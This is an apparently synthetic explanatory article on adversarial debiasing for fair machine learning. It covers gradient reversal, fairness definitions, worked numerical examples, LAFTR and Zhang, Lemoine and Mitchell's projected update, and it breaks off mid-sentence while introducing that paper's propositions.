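# Adversarial debiasing: how neural networks are trained to hide a protected attribute, and what it costs

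## What problem is adversarial debiasing meant to solve?

Adversarial debiasing trains a neural network so that its decisions depend as little as possible on a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex, race or age that should not affect the decision. Engineers train two networks side by side. One learns the task itself, such as predicting whether a loan applicant will repay. The other, the adversary, learns to predict the applicant's protected attribute from what the task network produces, and training adjusts the task network to make the adversary do badly. Researchers developed the method between 2015 and 2018, mostly on census and hospital records, and it is still an option in regulated industries. In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Sharma (2026), of the lending company Upstart, lists it among the methods a lender can use to find a "less discriminatory alternative", a model that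 does the same job with a smaller gap in outcomes between groups.

The first argument for adversarial debiasing is that a much simpler remedy, deleting the column that records race or sex before training, fails.

### Why deleting the column fails

A hypothetical lender has records on 1,000 past borrowers, 500 each from group 0 and group 1. In group 0, 60% repaid their loans, compared with 30% in group 1. The town has two postcodes, North and South. In group 1, 450 borrowers live in North, while 450 of those in group 0 live in South. Within each group, people in North and South repaid at the same rate, so a borrower's postcode helps predict repayment only because it indicates which group they probably belong to.

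If a model with access to the group column approved anyone with a better than even chance of repaying, it would approve everyone in group 0 and no one in group 1. In North, 165 of the 500 borrowers repaid (135 from group 1 and 30 from group 0), or 33%. In South, 285 of 500 repaid, or 57%. If the lender deletes the group column and retrains the model, it will therefore approve South and refuse North. Even without access to anyone's group, the new model lends to 90% of group 0 and 10% of group 1.

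Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call such stand-ins "redundant encodings" and reject "fairness through unawareness" because of them. In the legal literature, *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes the same problem in an AI system that receives no data on skin colour but learns that people from one postal code tend to default.

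In the invented town, the lender could delete the postcode too and lose nothing. This is harder with real data, for two reasons. The first is that the stand-in may not be a single column. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the example of a person's browsing history, where the pages visited reveal gender only in combination. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, explains how weak clues add up. Suppose two groups of equal size differ on average by a tenth of a standard deviation on each feature. The best possible guess at a person's group from one feature is right 52% of the time. With 100 independent features, it is right 69% of the time, and with 1,000, about 94%.

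The other reason is that stand-ins are often useful for prediction. Sharma's example is the length of an applicant's credit history, which helps lenders judge a loan but also correlates with age, a characteristic that US lenders are not allowed to use. Removing credit history length makes the predictions worse for everyone.

Deleting the protected attribute can still work in some cases. According to the textbook chapter, a small, hand-picked set of features may contain no good stand-in for it. The chapter also cautions that not every link to a protected attribute should be removed, since the right medication sometimes depends on race through real underlying causes. But a lender with hundreds of columns needs a way to keep what a postcode or credit history reveals about repayment while removing what it reveals about group membership. Adversarial debiasing attempts this inside the network,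 where the columns have already been combined.

### What goes on inside the network

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, and passes the results through a simple fixed function to the next. The weights are the part that training changes. For present purposes it helps to cut the chain in two:

x → encoder → h → task head → ŷ

The encoder turns the input x (income, postcode and so on) into a vector of numbers h, the representation. The space of all such vectors is the latent space. The task head turns h into the prediction ŷ. In the experiments in *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues, 2017), h was the output of a single 128-unit layer, so each person became a list of 128 numbers whose meanings nobody had chosen in advance.

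The loss is a single number that measures the network's error during training, and it is large when the predictions are poor. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true answer. If ŷ, the predicted chance of repayment, is 0.9, the loss is about 0.1 when the borrower repays and about 2.3 when the borrower defaults.

The gradient gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Training moves every weight a small step in the opposite direction, many thousands of times. The gradient is computed backwards from the loss, through the task head and into the encoder, so the encoder's weights shift towards an h that helps the head predict repayment. If group membership helps to predict repayment, training favours an h from which group can be read, whether or not x has a group column. Adversarial debiasing attaches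 an adversary to the network and uses its gradient to make group harder to read from h.

### Three definitions of a fair decision

Training a network to be fair first requires choosing what to equalise. In the definitions below, a is the protected attribute (0 or 1), y is the true label (1 means "repays") and ŷ is the decision (1 means "approved"). Three definitions of fairness recur in this literature.

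Demographic parity requires that each group receive approvals at the same rate:

P(ŷ = 1 | a = 0) = P(ŷ = 1 | a = 1)

Equalized odds makes the same comparison separately among people who would repay and people who would default:

P(ŷ = 1 | a = 0, y = k) = P(ŷ = 1 | a = 1, y = k), for k = 0 and for k = 1

This amounts to equal false positive rates (defaulters approved) and equal false negative rates (repayers refused). Hardt and colleagues also proposed a weaker condition, equality of opportunity, which keeps only the case k = 1, so people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to. Papers follow different conventions for which outcome counts as "positive".

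Here are 200 new applicants to the invented lender, with the same repayment rates as before.

| Group | Would repay | Repayers approved | Would default | Defaulters approved | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (100 applicants) | 60 | 48 | 40 | 8 | 56 |
| 1 (100 applicants) | 30 | 24 | 70 | 14 | 38 |

The lender approves 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in both groups, so equalized odds and equality of opportunity both hold. Demographic parity fails because 56% of group 0 get loans, compared with only 38% of group 1.

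The clash is not an accident of these counts. Let t be the share of repayers approved and f the share of defaulters approved, the same in both groups, and let p₀ and p₁ be the two base rates, a base rate being the share of a group whose true label is positive. A group's approval rate is then t·p + f·(1 − p), and the gap between the groups is

(t − f) × (p₀ − p₁) = (0.8 − 0.2) × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.18

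That product is zero only if the base rates are equal or if t = f, which means the lender approves repayers and defaulters at the same rate and so does no better than chance. When base rates differ, a lender that does better than chance can therefore satisfy demographic parity or equalized odds, but not both.

Suppose this lender enforces parity by raising group 1's approvals from 38 to 56. Only 6 repayers in that group were without a loan, so at least 12 of the 18 new loans go to people who will default, and the group's false positive rate rises from 20% to at least 37%.

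Base rates usually differ between groups. Many papers on the method use the Adult dataset, US census records from which a model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. In the test data used in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018), 30% of the men and 11% of the women earned more than that.

The choice between the two definitions depends largely on how far one trusts the labels, which no training method can settle. Hardt and colleagues object that demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor, since approving exactly the 60 and the 30 who will repay violates it. They also point out that a lender could satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. Equalized odds allows a perfect predictor, but it relies on the label y. If past injustice has shaped the labels, equal error rates measured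 against them prove little about fairness. In *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, Chouldechova and Roth (2018) give the example of models meant to predict crime, whose training data record arrests. They also note that nobody observes whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so a real lender could not fill in the table above.

### Hiding the attribute from the prediction or from the representation

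The adversary can read either the final prediction, ŷ, or the representation behind it, h. This choice matters for nearly every claim people make about the method.

Hiding a from h is a stronger requirement than demographic parity. If h contains no information about a, neither does anything computed from h alone, so every task head attached to h will satisfy demographic parity. But a head can also satisfy parity when h does contain a. For example, h might consist of two numbers, a repayment score unrelated to group and the applicant's group. A head that gives the second number zero weight satisfies parity, even though the group can be read directly from h.

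Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018) made the relation exact in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*. An adversary's score is the share of group 0 it identifies correctly plus the share of group 1 it identifies correctly, minus 1, so blind guessing scores 0 and perfect identification scores 1. If an adversary sees only the lender's decisions from the table, and guesses "group 0" for everyone approved and "group 1" for everyone refused, it is right about 56% of group 0 and 62% of group 1. Its score is 0.56 + 0.62 − 1 = 0.18, which is exactly the parity gap.

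The same trick works on any head, so the best possible adversary reading h must score at least as high as the largest parity gap that any head on h could produce. Lowering that score limits the parity gap in every future use of h, whereas an adversary that reads only ŷ limits it for one decision.

The example also shows that whether the protected attribute a counts as hidden depends on the fairness definition. The table satisfies equalized odds, but the adversary can still predict a better than chance because approval is correlated with repayment and the groups repay at different rates. To train for equalized odds, engineers therefore also give the adversary the true label y, so that it benefits only from information about a that y doesn't already provide.

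Whether the stronger version is worth having depends on who will use the network. A lender making one kind of decision may care only about ŷ, but a company that sells representations cannot know what heads its customers will attach. Madras and colleagues tested the second case on insurance and medical records of more than 60,000 patients, with age over or under 70 as the protected attribute. They trained an encoder, froze it, and then trained heads with no fairness constraint on ten new medical prediction tasks. Of the five models they compared, the one whose adversary was given h came closest to equalized odds on seven of the ten tasks. The model whose adversary was given only the prediction did about as well, on average, as one trained with a plain fairness penalty and no adversary.

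Beutel and colleagues observe that enforcing an exactly unbiased representation may harm accuracy. The guarantee also assumes the best possible adversary, which no one has. Chouldechova and Roth warn that a later user with a more powerful model may recover information the training adversary missed.

### Where the method came from

Researchers tried to remove protected attributes from representations before they used adversaries to do it. Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, trained a representation to lose group membership and keep everything else by directly penalizing differences between the groups. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, introduced the gradient reversal layer, which flips the sign of the adversary's gradient on its way back to the encoder. They built it for domain adaptation, the problem of making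 a model trained on one kind of data, such as synthetic images, work on another. Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, drew on that line of work and trained an adversary to predict sex or race from the representation. In 2017 Beutel and colleagues used a reversed gradient for the same purpose on the Adult data. A year later Zhang and colleagues gave the adversary the model's prediction instead of its representation and changed the rule for updating the weights.

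## How does gradient reversal remove an attribute from a network's representation?

An adversary attached to the representation h has a loss of its own, L_adv, which measures how badly it predicts a, alongside the task loss, L_task. Training moves the adversary's weights so as to lower L_adv. It moves the weights of the encoder and the task head so as to lower

L_task − λ · L_adv

where λ, the adversary weight, is a positive number that the engineer chooses. Because of the minus sign, a worse adversary means a better score for the encoder. The task head has no influence on L_adv, so it simply learns the task.

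Mathematicians call this a minimax problem: one set of weights minimises a quantity that another set maximises. Training cannot just run downhill to a lowest point, because what is downhill for the encoder is uphill for the adversary. It looks instead for a saddle point, where neither side could do better by changing its own weights alone. Ganin and Lempitsky search for one by repeating three small updates, in which μ is the step size and each name stands for the weights of that part:

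```
encoder   ← encoder   − μ · (gradient of L_task − λ · gradient of L_adv)
head      ← head      − μ · gradient of L_task
adversary ← adversary − μ · gradient of L_adv
```

Only the minus sign inside the bracket is unusual. With a plus sign, the network would learn both tasks together, and training would push the encoder to make the attribute *a* easier to predict from its representation, as Beutel and colleagues point out.

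### The gradient reversal layer

Standard training software takes a single loss and moves every weight downhill on it. Here the encoder has to go uphill on L_adv while the adversary goes downhill on the same number. The gradient reversal layer makes this possible in one backward pass. It sits between h and the adversary, and its behaviour depends on the direction of travel:

forward: R(h) = h  backward: dR/dh = −λ

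No real function satisfies both equations, since the derivative of h with respect to itself is 1. The trick works because software lets a programmer define a layer's forward and backward computations separately. A training loop then looks like this:

```
for each batch (x, y, a):
    h     = encoder(x)
    y_hat = head(h)
    a_hat = adversary(reverse(h, lambda))   # forward: h passes unchanged
    loss  = task_loss(y_hat, y) + adversary_loss(a_hat, a)
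    backpropagate(loss)                     # backward: times -lambda at reverse()
    move every weight one step downhill
```

The gradient of the adversary's loss first passes back through the adversary with its normal sign, so the adversary improves. The gradient reversal layer then flips the sign before the gradient enters the encoder.

The code adds the two losses because the layer already supplies the minus sign. The formula in the longer journal version of the method, *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015), also has −λ in front of the adversary's term. Copying that formula into code that uses the layer would reverse the sign twice for the encoder and once for the adversary, so the adversary would get worse while the encoder made the attribute *a* easier to detect. The paper's separate update rules have the right signs.

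The reversal layer lets the adversary train to predict a correctly while only the encoder trains against it. Raff and Sylvester (2018), in *Gradient Reversal Against Discrimination*, explain why training the whole adversary branch to give wrong answers fails. The branch could learn to identify a very well and then invert the answer in its last layers, or "throw the game", as they put it. The loss would look excellent, but h would still contain a.

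Ganin and Lempitsky first tested the layer on images, using it to hide which dataset an image came from. A network trained on plain handwritten digits recognised 57% of digits superimposed on colour photographs. With the layer and unlabelled examples of the superimposed digits, it recognised 81%. A network trained directly on labelled examples of the superimposed digits reached 99%. The layer failed to adapt a network from handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers.

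### One step by hand

Suppose h is a single number, currently 1, and the head and the adversary both apply the logistic function σ, which turns any number into a probability. Since σ(1) = 0.731, the head gives a 73.1% chance that y = 1, and the adversary gives the same chance that a = 1. With logarithmic loss, the gradient at h is the predicted probability minus the true value. A negative gradient means raising h would lower the loss.

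For a person with y = 1 and a = 1, both gradients are 0.731 − 1 = −0.269. At λ = 1 the layer turns the adversary's gradient into +0.269, so the two cancel and this person's data does not change the encoder. For a person with y = 1 and a = 0, the task gradient is still −0.269, but the adversary's is +0.731, which the layer turns into −0.731. The total is −1.0, nearly four times the task gradient alone.

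| y | a | Task gradient | Adversary gradient | After reversal | Total at h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.269 | −0.269 | +0.269 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.269 | +0.731 | −0.731 | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | +0.731 | −0.269 | +0.269 | +1 |
| 0 | 0 | +0.731 | +0.731 | −0.731 | 0 |

The totals are whole numbers because (σ(h) − y) − (σ(h) − a) = a − y for any h. Reversal cancels the gradient from examples where label and attribute agree and enlarges it where they disagree. The encoder therefore learns mainly from people for whom the attribute is a poor predictor of the label.

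Changing λ changes the size and direction of each person's contribution. At λ = 0.5, the person with y = 1 and a = 1 contributes −0.135, half the ordinary push, and that step still helps the adversary a little. Zhang and colleagues later added a projection term to prevent this. At λ = 2, the same person contributes +0.269, and the encoder moves against the task.

In this example the head and the adversary use h in exactly the same way, so any change to h that improves one's predictions also improves the other's. In a real network, h has many numbers, and some combinations of them help to predict y but carry no information about a. Along those directions the adversary's gradient averages out to about zero, so it doesn't oppose the task gradient.

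### What a perfect adversary measures

Making one classifier fail is not the same as removing information. The link between the two comes from what the adversary's loss measures when the adversary is as good as it can be. Let p(a|h) be the true probability of each group among people with representation h, and let q(a|h) be the adversary's estimate. The average logarithmic loss splits into two parts:

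L_adv = H(a|h) + D

The conditional entropy H(a|h) is the uncertainty about a that remains once h is known. D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between p and q, which measures the adversary's estimation error. D is never negative and is zero only when q equals p, so the lowest loss any adversary can reach is H(a|h).

The mutual information between h and a is the amount by which knowing h reduces uncertainty about a:

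I(h;a) = H(a) − H(a|h)

H(a) depends only on the sizes of the groups, which training cannot change, so raising the best adversary's loss lowers the mutual information by the same amount.

The invented lender has two equal groups, so H(a) = ln 2 = 0.693, using natural logarithms. If the encoder passed on only the postcode, the odds between the groups would be 90 to 10 in each half of town. H(a|h) would then be 0.325 and the mutual information 0.368. If both groups were equally likely at every value of h, the best adversary's loss would be 0.693 and the mutual information would be zero. h would then be independent of a, so every head would satisfy demographic parity.

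If the adversary also receives y, as it does in training for equalized odds, its lowest loss becomes H(a|h,y).

In this identity, D is above zero because a real adversary is never perfect. The encoder can raise L_adv by removing information about a, which increases H(a|h) and makes the model fairer, or by exploiting the adversary's mistakes, which increases D without making the model fairer.

### Keeping the information that other tasks need

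Edwards and Storkey note that an encoder can hide a from any adversary by giving every person the same h. The task loss prevents this, but it preserves only the information that the task needs. They therefore added a decoder, a network that reconstructs x from h, and included its error in the loss.

They strictly alternated updates instead of using a reversal layer. One batch of data updated the adversary, and the next updated the encoder, decoder and task head. This aims at the same kind of saddle point but takes two passes instead of one. They tried 100 random settings on the Adult census data, with sex as the protected attribute, and on about 100,000 US hospital records, with race as the protected attribute. On both datasets, they got a better trade-off between accuracy and the parity gap than the earlier method of Zemel and colleagues over most of the range. On Adult, the parity gap shrank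 roughly linearly as they gave the adversary more weight relative to the task, until further increases had little effect.

The decoder also lets the method remove information from the input itself. In a second experiment, Edwards and Storkey added text to half the photographs in a set of faces, and the adversary predicted from each reconstructed picture whether the original had contained text. The network learned to replace the words with plausible image content, although its training data included no pairs showing the same photograph with and without text.

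Madras and colleagues, whose method is called LAFTR, used a decoder when they trained representations for reuse on new medical tasks. They explain that without the decoder, the adversary would remove everything irrelevant to the original label. They got better results when they dropped the task loss and trained the encoder with only the reconstruction and adversarial losses.

### Choosing the kind of fairness through the adversary

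Beutel and colleagues showed that an engineer can change the fairness definition without changing the network, by choosing which people the adversary trains on. If the lender's adversary trains on both borrowers who repaid and borrowers who defaulted, the encoder has to hide a for everyone, which leads towards demographic parity. If the adversary trains only on borrowers who repaid, the encoder has to hide group membership only for them and can still encode it for defaulters, which leads to equality of opportunity. Training only on defaulters leads to equal treatment of people who would default.

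To test this on Adult, they gave the adversary its own stream of data and ran each version ten times. Without an adversary, the model was 82.3% accurate with a parity gap of 0.19. As the theory predicts, training the adversary on only high earners or only low earners improved equality most within that group. Training it on both improved every measure. In most cases, giving the adversary data on just 500 people, 1.5% of the training set, had a significant effect, which matters to a company that knows the protected attribute for only a small sample of its customers.

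Madras and colleagues control the same choice through the adversary's input and loss. *Learning Controllable Fair Representations* (2018), which proposes a rival method, reports results for the three versions of LAFTR on Adult and measures the equalized odds gap as the difference in false positive rates plus the difference in false negative rates.

| LAFTR trained for | Parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Equality of opportunity gap |
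|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 0.029 | 0.244 | 0.027 |
| Equalized odds | 0.125 | 0.074 | 0.037 |
| Equality of opportunity | 0.098 | 0.154 | 0.022 |

Each version does best on the measure it was trained for. The version trained for demographic parity has by far the largest equalized odds gap, as the conflict between the two definitions would suggest.

Some later versions of LAFTR use a reversal layer instead of alternating steps, including one in *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization* (2022). That paper also includes CFair, a related method that uses two adversaries, one for each value of the true label.

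### Groups of unequal size

LAFTR also replaces the adversary's logarithmic loss, and Madras and colleagues illustrate why with a small example. Suppose h is a single bit and group 1 makes up 5% of the population. Of every 100 people, 92 in group 0 have h = 0 and 3 have h = 1, while 3 in group 1 have h = 0 and 2 have h = 1. For either value of h, a person is more likely to belong to group 0, so an adversary trained on the logarithmic loss predicts group 0 for everyone and appears unable to detect group membership. Yet a lender who approved everyone with h = 1 would approve 40% of group 1 and 3% of group 0.

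They fix this by averaging the adversary's absolute error within each group and then adding the averages, so that a small group counts as much as a large one. The best adversary now predicts a = h and scores 0.37, which is exactly the lender's parity gap.

The example slightly overstates the case against the logarithmic loss. Although the adversary always guesses the same group, it assigns group 1 a probability of 3% when h = 0 and 40% when h = 1, so the encoder still receives a weak signal. The mutual information in the example is 0.032. Resampling the data to make the groups equal in size raises it to 0.115 and strengthens the signal.

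This fits what Beutel and colleagues found when they gave the adversary equal numbers of men and women. Compared with a random sample, the balanced data narrowed the fairness gaps much more and made the results vary less from run to run, but accuracy fell further. Balancing the data may be the more practical fix. Madras and colleagues admit that the absolute error can be hard to optimise with gradients, and *Learning Controllable Fair Representations* points out that LAFTR cannot handle an attribute with more than two values.

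### Several attributes and a very large λ

Raff and Sylvester's GRAD is the simplest of these designs. A shared trunk splits into a task branch and an attribute branch, with gradient reversal at the split and an optional decoder. Each of the three parts has two layers of 40 units. Raff and Sylvester set λ to 100 without tuning it and report that any value from 50 to 2,000 works equally well.

There is reason to doubt that last claim. On Adult, GRAD's task-specific version was 75.4% accurate, with a parity gap of 0.0000 and a "consistency" score of 1.0000, meaning that everyone received the same prediction as their nearest neighbours. A model that predicted a low income for everyone would also have a gap of zero and a consistency of one, and it would be right about three quarters of the time, because about three quarters of people in the data have low incomes. The network had very probably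 collapsed into giving everyone the same answer. Raff and Sylvester's selection rule favours this outcome, because they kept the stage of training with the smallest parity gap and used accuracy only to break ties. A collapse would also explain why the exact value of λ made no difference.

Raff and Sylvester's experiment with two protected attributes, which used hospital records of diabetes patients, is more informative. Its consistency scores were well below one, so the networks were not making the same prediction for every patient. An ordinary network had parity gaps of 0.042 by race and 0.046 by gender. Protecting race alone cut the race gap to 0.002 but raised the gender gap to 0.071. Protecting gender alone raised the race gap to 0.079. Protecting both brought each gap to about 0.003. When a network can't use one attribute, it probably relies more on others that correlate with it. A lender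 that protects sex but not race could therefore make racial disparities worse.

Extending the method to several attributes is simple, because each can have its own adversary. Rohanian, Kouchaki and colleagues (2022), in *Privacy-Aware Early Detection of COVID-19 through Adversarial Training*, attached adversaries for age, gender and ethnicity to a model that predicts COVID-19 from blood tests and vital signs. A reversal layer allowed a single backward pass to train the model and all three adversaries.

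### How training fails, and the usual remedies

The entropy argument assumes that the adversary is always optimal. In practice, the adversary improves in small steps while its input representation keeps changing. Edwards and Storkey say that the encoder gets uninformative gradients if the adversary is incompetent and weak gradients if it is very competent.

The arithmetic in the worked step explains the weak gradients. If the adversary gives a probability of 0.99 to the correct group, its gradient is only 0.01 in size, so reversing it barely moves the encoder just when h is most revealing. Ganin and Lempitsky describe an alternative, borrowed from work on image generators, in which the encoder minimises the adversary's loss on flipped labels. This raises the gradient in the same situation to 0.99, but it brought no significant improvement in their experiments. Edwards and Storkey tried freezing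 whichever side was too far ahead, which sometimes helped. They stopped updating the adversary when its accuracy passed 90%, and stopped updating the encoder when the adversary's accuracy fell below 60%.

Early in training the adversary knows nothing, so its gradients are mostly noise. The common remedy is a warm-up, which starts λ at zero and raises it gradually. Ganin and Lempitsky used

λ = 2 / (1 + e^(−10p)) − 1

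where p is the fraction of training completed. This gives 0.46 after a tenth of the run and 0.99 at the halfway point. Ganin and colleagues add a detail that is easy to miss: the warm-up should apply to the encoder only. If λ also multiplied the adversary's own updates, the adversary would hardly learn at the start and would lag behind when λ rose. They kept its factor at 1 throughout, and note that giving the adversary its own, larger step size has the same effect.

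That is the main argument for separate optimisers, one for the adversary and one for everything else. The engineer can then set the adversary's step size independently, or update it several times for each update of the encoder. Separate updates do not guarantee stability. Madras and colleagues alternated single steps and still attributed some uneven results to the instability of adversarial training. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) proposes to stabilise training by dampening the interaction between the adversary and the rest of the network, and by using several adversaries of increasing strength.

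A single outlier can also destabilise the reversal layer. The gradient at h is the adversary's error multiplied by its weights, so it can become very large when those weights have grown. *Domain-adversarial training of multi-speaker TTS* (2020), a paper on speech synthesis, describes this problem and notes that capping the size of the adversary's gradient prevents it.

The most misleading failure occurs when the adversary is confidently wrong rather than uncertain. Suppose the two groups are equal in size and the adversary assigns 90% probability to the wrong group for every person. Its loss is −ln 0.1 = 2.30, compared with 0.69 for assigning 50% to each group, so the encoder scores very well on its objective. But H(a|h) cannot exceed H(a), which is 0.69, so at least 1.61 of that loss is D, the adversary's own error. The groups are still perfectly separate in h, so an attacker, meaning a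 fresh classifier trained on h after the model is finished, would identify everyone's group.

In *Ethical Adversaries*, Delobelle, Temple and colleagues (2020) consider this a major limitation of gradient reversal. They argue that, in the worst case, the shared layers reach an "opposite optimum" and still encode the protected attribute. They address this by generating altered examples that a stand-in classifier gets wrong, adding them to the training data, and retraining.

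Their warning is sound, but a confidently wrong adversary is not a stable end point. It could immediately reduce its loss by inverting its predictions, so this state lasts only while the adversary learns too slowly to keep up with the encoder. When it catches up, the reversed gradient starts to push the encoder the other way, and the two may oscillate. A faster adversary or a smaller λ is therefore the natural first thing to try.

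By the entropy identity, the adversary's loss should settle near H(a), which is 0.69 for equal groups and about 0.63 for the Adult data, where 67% of the people are men. If the loss stays well above H(a), the encoder is exploiting the adversary's errors. A loss near H(a) doesn't prove that the attribute is gone, because the loss also settles there when the adversary is too weak to learn anything.

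### Recent systems that use the layer

The reversal layer has changed little since 2014. Yesmin and Akter (2025), in *Toward Equitable Recovery*, use it in a model that predicts flood damage in Bangladesh so that aid can go where it is needed. The encoder has three layers, and the adversary predicts from h which of 11 districts a place is in. They set λ to 1.0 and trained for 100 epochs (passes through the data) in batches of 32, using Adam, a common optimiser, with a step size of 0.001. The largest difference between districts in average predicted damage fell from $6.5 million to $3.8 million.

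The evidence behind these figures is thin. The dataset has 87 rows, and Yesmin and Akter tested on 17 of them, fewer than two per district. They also give the remaining difference in error between the two main regions as $0.67 million in one place and as zero in another. A more basic problem is that the floods hit some districts much harder than others, so a model that evens out its predictions across districts may divert aid from the worst-hit districts as well as reduce bias.

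Researchers now often use the gradient reversal layer as the standard baseline for new methods to beat. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) study networks that outline objects in images, such as skin lesions, when human annotators have drawn the outlines less carefully for one group than for another. All their models use the same standard image network, and one baseline adds a group classifier behind a reversal layer. Their own method gives the network the group as an input during training, rather than hiding it, so that the network can learn each group's annotation style. It then processes every new image as if it came from the group with the cleaner labels.

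## What did Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell propose in 2018?

Zhang and colleagues still trained two networks against each other, but they gave the adversary the final prediction ŷ instead of the representation h. They also added a new update rule that stops the task network from taking steps that help the adversary.

### The adversary reads the output, not the latent space

Zhang and colleagues call the task network the predictor. In their 2018 design, the adversary receives the predictor's output but nothing from its hidden layers. In their income experiment on the Adult data, the predictor had no hidden layers because it was a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and applies σ.

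Later work often describes the method differently from the 2018 paper. He, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Bias Exposure for Fair Interpretable Predictions*, cite the paper for training an encoder with reversed gradients, and say that their adversarial debiasing baseline debiases the model's latent space. Majumder, He and McAuley (2022) repeat this description in *InterFair*. The software page shortcut-detect's *Adversarial Debiasing (M04)* credits the 2018 paper with a gradient reversal layer that cleans embeddings. These descriptions fit Beutel and colleagues' 2017 model much better. A survey, *Modeling Techniques for Machine Learning Fairness* (2021), correctly classifies the design as "prediction-layer debiasing" but then describes the adversary as predicting the attribute from representations. *Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates* (2025) describes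 the method correctly, and AIF360, IBM's fairness toolkit, implements it correctly.

The mix-up matters because hiding the protected attribute a from the prediction ŷ secures demographic parity only for that model's predictions, while hiding it from the hidden representation h secures parity for every head built on h. Results for a "latent space" baseline therefore may not apply to the 2018 algorithm, or vice versa.

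Madras and colleagues found that when an adversary received only a model's prediction and the true label, age was just as easy to guess from the model's internal representation as it was without an adversary. They tested this by training a new network to guess from each model's representation whether a patient was over 70. Always guessing the more common age group is right about 74% of the time. The new network was right 78.7% of the time for both the ordinary model and the model trained with that adversary. It was right 76.1% of the time when the adversary had received the representation itself.

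They also show that an adversary that sees only the model's output can be unnecessary. For yes-or-no predictions, its best score is the parity gap, so training against it amounts to adding that gap to the loss as a penalty. An adversary is more useful when the prediction or the attribute is continuous, such as a salary or an age, and Zhang and colleagues' method covers those cases without modification.

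In the output-only version, the adversary receives the predictor's score, say 0.73, rather than the final yes or no, because a hard decision gives no usable gradient. Using the score also strengthens the method, because if the score is independent of a, parity holds at every cut-off a lender might choose.

### The adversary's inputs set the fairness definition

An engineer chooses between the three definitions of fairness by changing what the adversary receives:

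| Definition | Adversary's input | Adversary's training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | ŷ | Everyone |
| Equalized odds | ŷ and y | Everyone |
| Equality of opportunity | ŷ | Only people with one true label, such as y = 1 |

This works for the invented lender's 200 new applicants because an adversary that receives only the decision can use the gap in approval rates to guess the protected attribute. Training will therefore narrow that gap.

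For equalized odds, the adversary also receives y, which here is whether the person would repay. Among people who would repay, the lender approves 48 from group 0 and 24 from group 1, and refuses 12 and 6, so the ratio is 2 to 1 among both the approved and the refused. Among people who would default, it approves 8 and 14 and refuses 32 and 56, so the ratio is 4 to 7 in both cases. Once the adversary has y, the decision gives it no further information about the group, so training does not change this lender's decisions. Training the adversary only on repayers would not change them either, even if the lender approved defaulters from the two groups at very different rates.

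Ready-made versions differ in which inputs they pass to the adversary, so this is worth checking before using one. AIF360's documentation describes hiding the attribute from the predictions, which sounds like demographic parity, but the code always gives the adversary the true labels and so trains for equalized odds. Fairlearn, another open-source toolkit, lets users choose between the two, according to its guide, *Adversarial Mitigation*.

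### The projected update

Let g be the gradient of the task loss with respect to the predictor's weights, and let q be the gradient of the adversary's loss with respect to the same weights. Plain gradient reversal takes a step of size η against g − λq. Zhang and colleagues step against

g − proj_q g − λq, where proj_q g = (g·q / |q|²) q

The projection, proj_q g, is the part of the task gradient g that lies along q. The dot product g·q is positive when a step that improves the task also helps the adversary.

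If a predictor has two weights, with g = (2, 1), q = (1, 0) and λ = 1, the projection of g onto q is (2, 0). A small step changes each loss by about −η times the dot product of its gradient with the direction in the table.

| Rule | Steps against | Change in adversary's loss | Change in task loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reversal | (2, 1) − (1, 0) = (1, 1) | −η | −3η |
| Projected | (2, 1) − (2, 0) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1) | +η | +η |

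The plain rule lowers the adversary's loss by η, so it makes the attribute easier to predict. This happens because the task gradient on the first weight is too large for a λ of 1 to outweigh. The projected rule raises the adversary's loss by η, but it also raises the task loss by η. In general, a small projected step raises the adversary's loss by ηλ|q|², whatever the task gradient is.

Collecting the terms in q shows what the new rule amounts to:

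g − proj_q g − λq = g − (λ + g·q / |q|²) q

This update is gradient reversal with a weight of λ + g·q/|q|², recomputed at every step. In the example the weight is 1 + 2 = 3, so plain reversal with λ = 3 gives the same step. The projection therefore changes only the weight, making it large enough to stop the task from helping the adversary. An engineer could otherwise find that weight only by trial and error.

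The recomputed weight can also be too small. If the task gradient is changed to g = (−2, 1), improving the task already raises the adversary's loss, and the weight becomes 1 − 2 = −1. Plain reversal would raise the adversary's loss by 3η and cut the task loss by 7η, while the projected rule raises the adversary's loss by only η and cuts the task loss by only 3η. Zhang and colleagues justify the projection with a diagram of the case where the two goals conflict, and do not discuss this one. Applying the projection only when g·q is positive would avoid the problem.

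Celis and Keswani (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Learning for Fair Classification*, compared the two rules on the Adult data and on altered copies in which they made income depend more strongly on sex. They divided the lower group's rate of positive predictions by the higher group's, so a ratio of 1 means parity. The projected rule always came closer to 1. With ordinary gradient descent, the plain rule's ratio started high but soon dropped during training.

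This comparison makes the projection look better than it should, because λ was only 0.1/√t at step t in the runs they plotted over time, so the plain rule put little weight on fairness. They also found that shrinking λ faster or slower hardly changed the projected rule's results. That makes sense if g·q/|q|² made up most of the weight.

### What the propositions prove

Zhang and colleagues give three propositions. The main one concerns the adversary's loss L_adv(W, U), where W stands for the predictor's weights and U for the adversary's. It assumes that:

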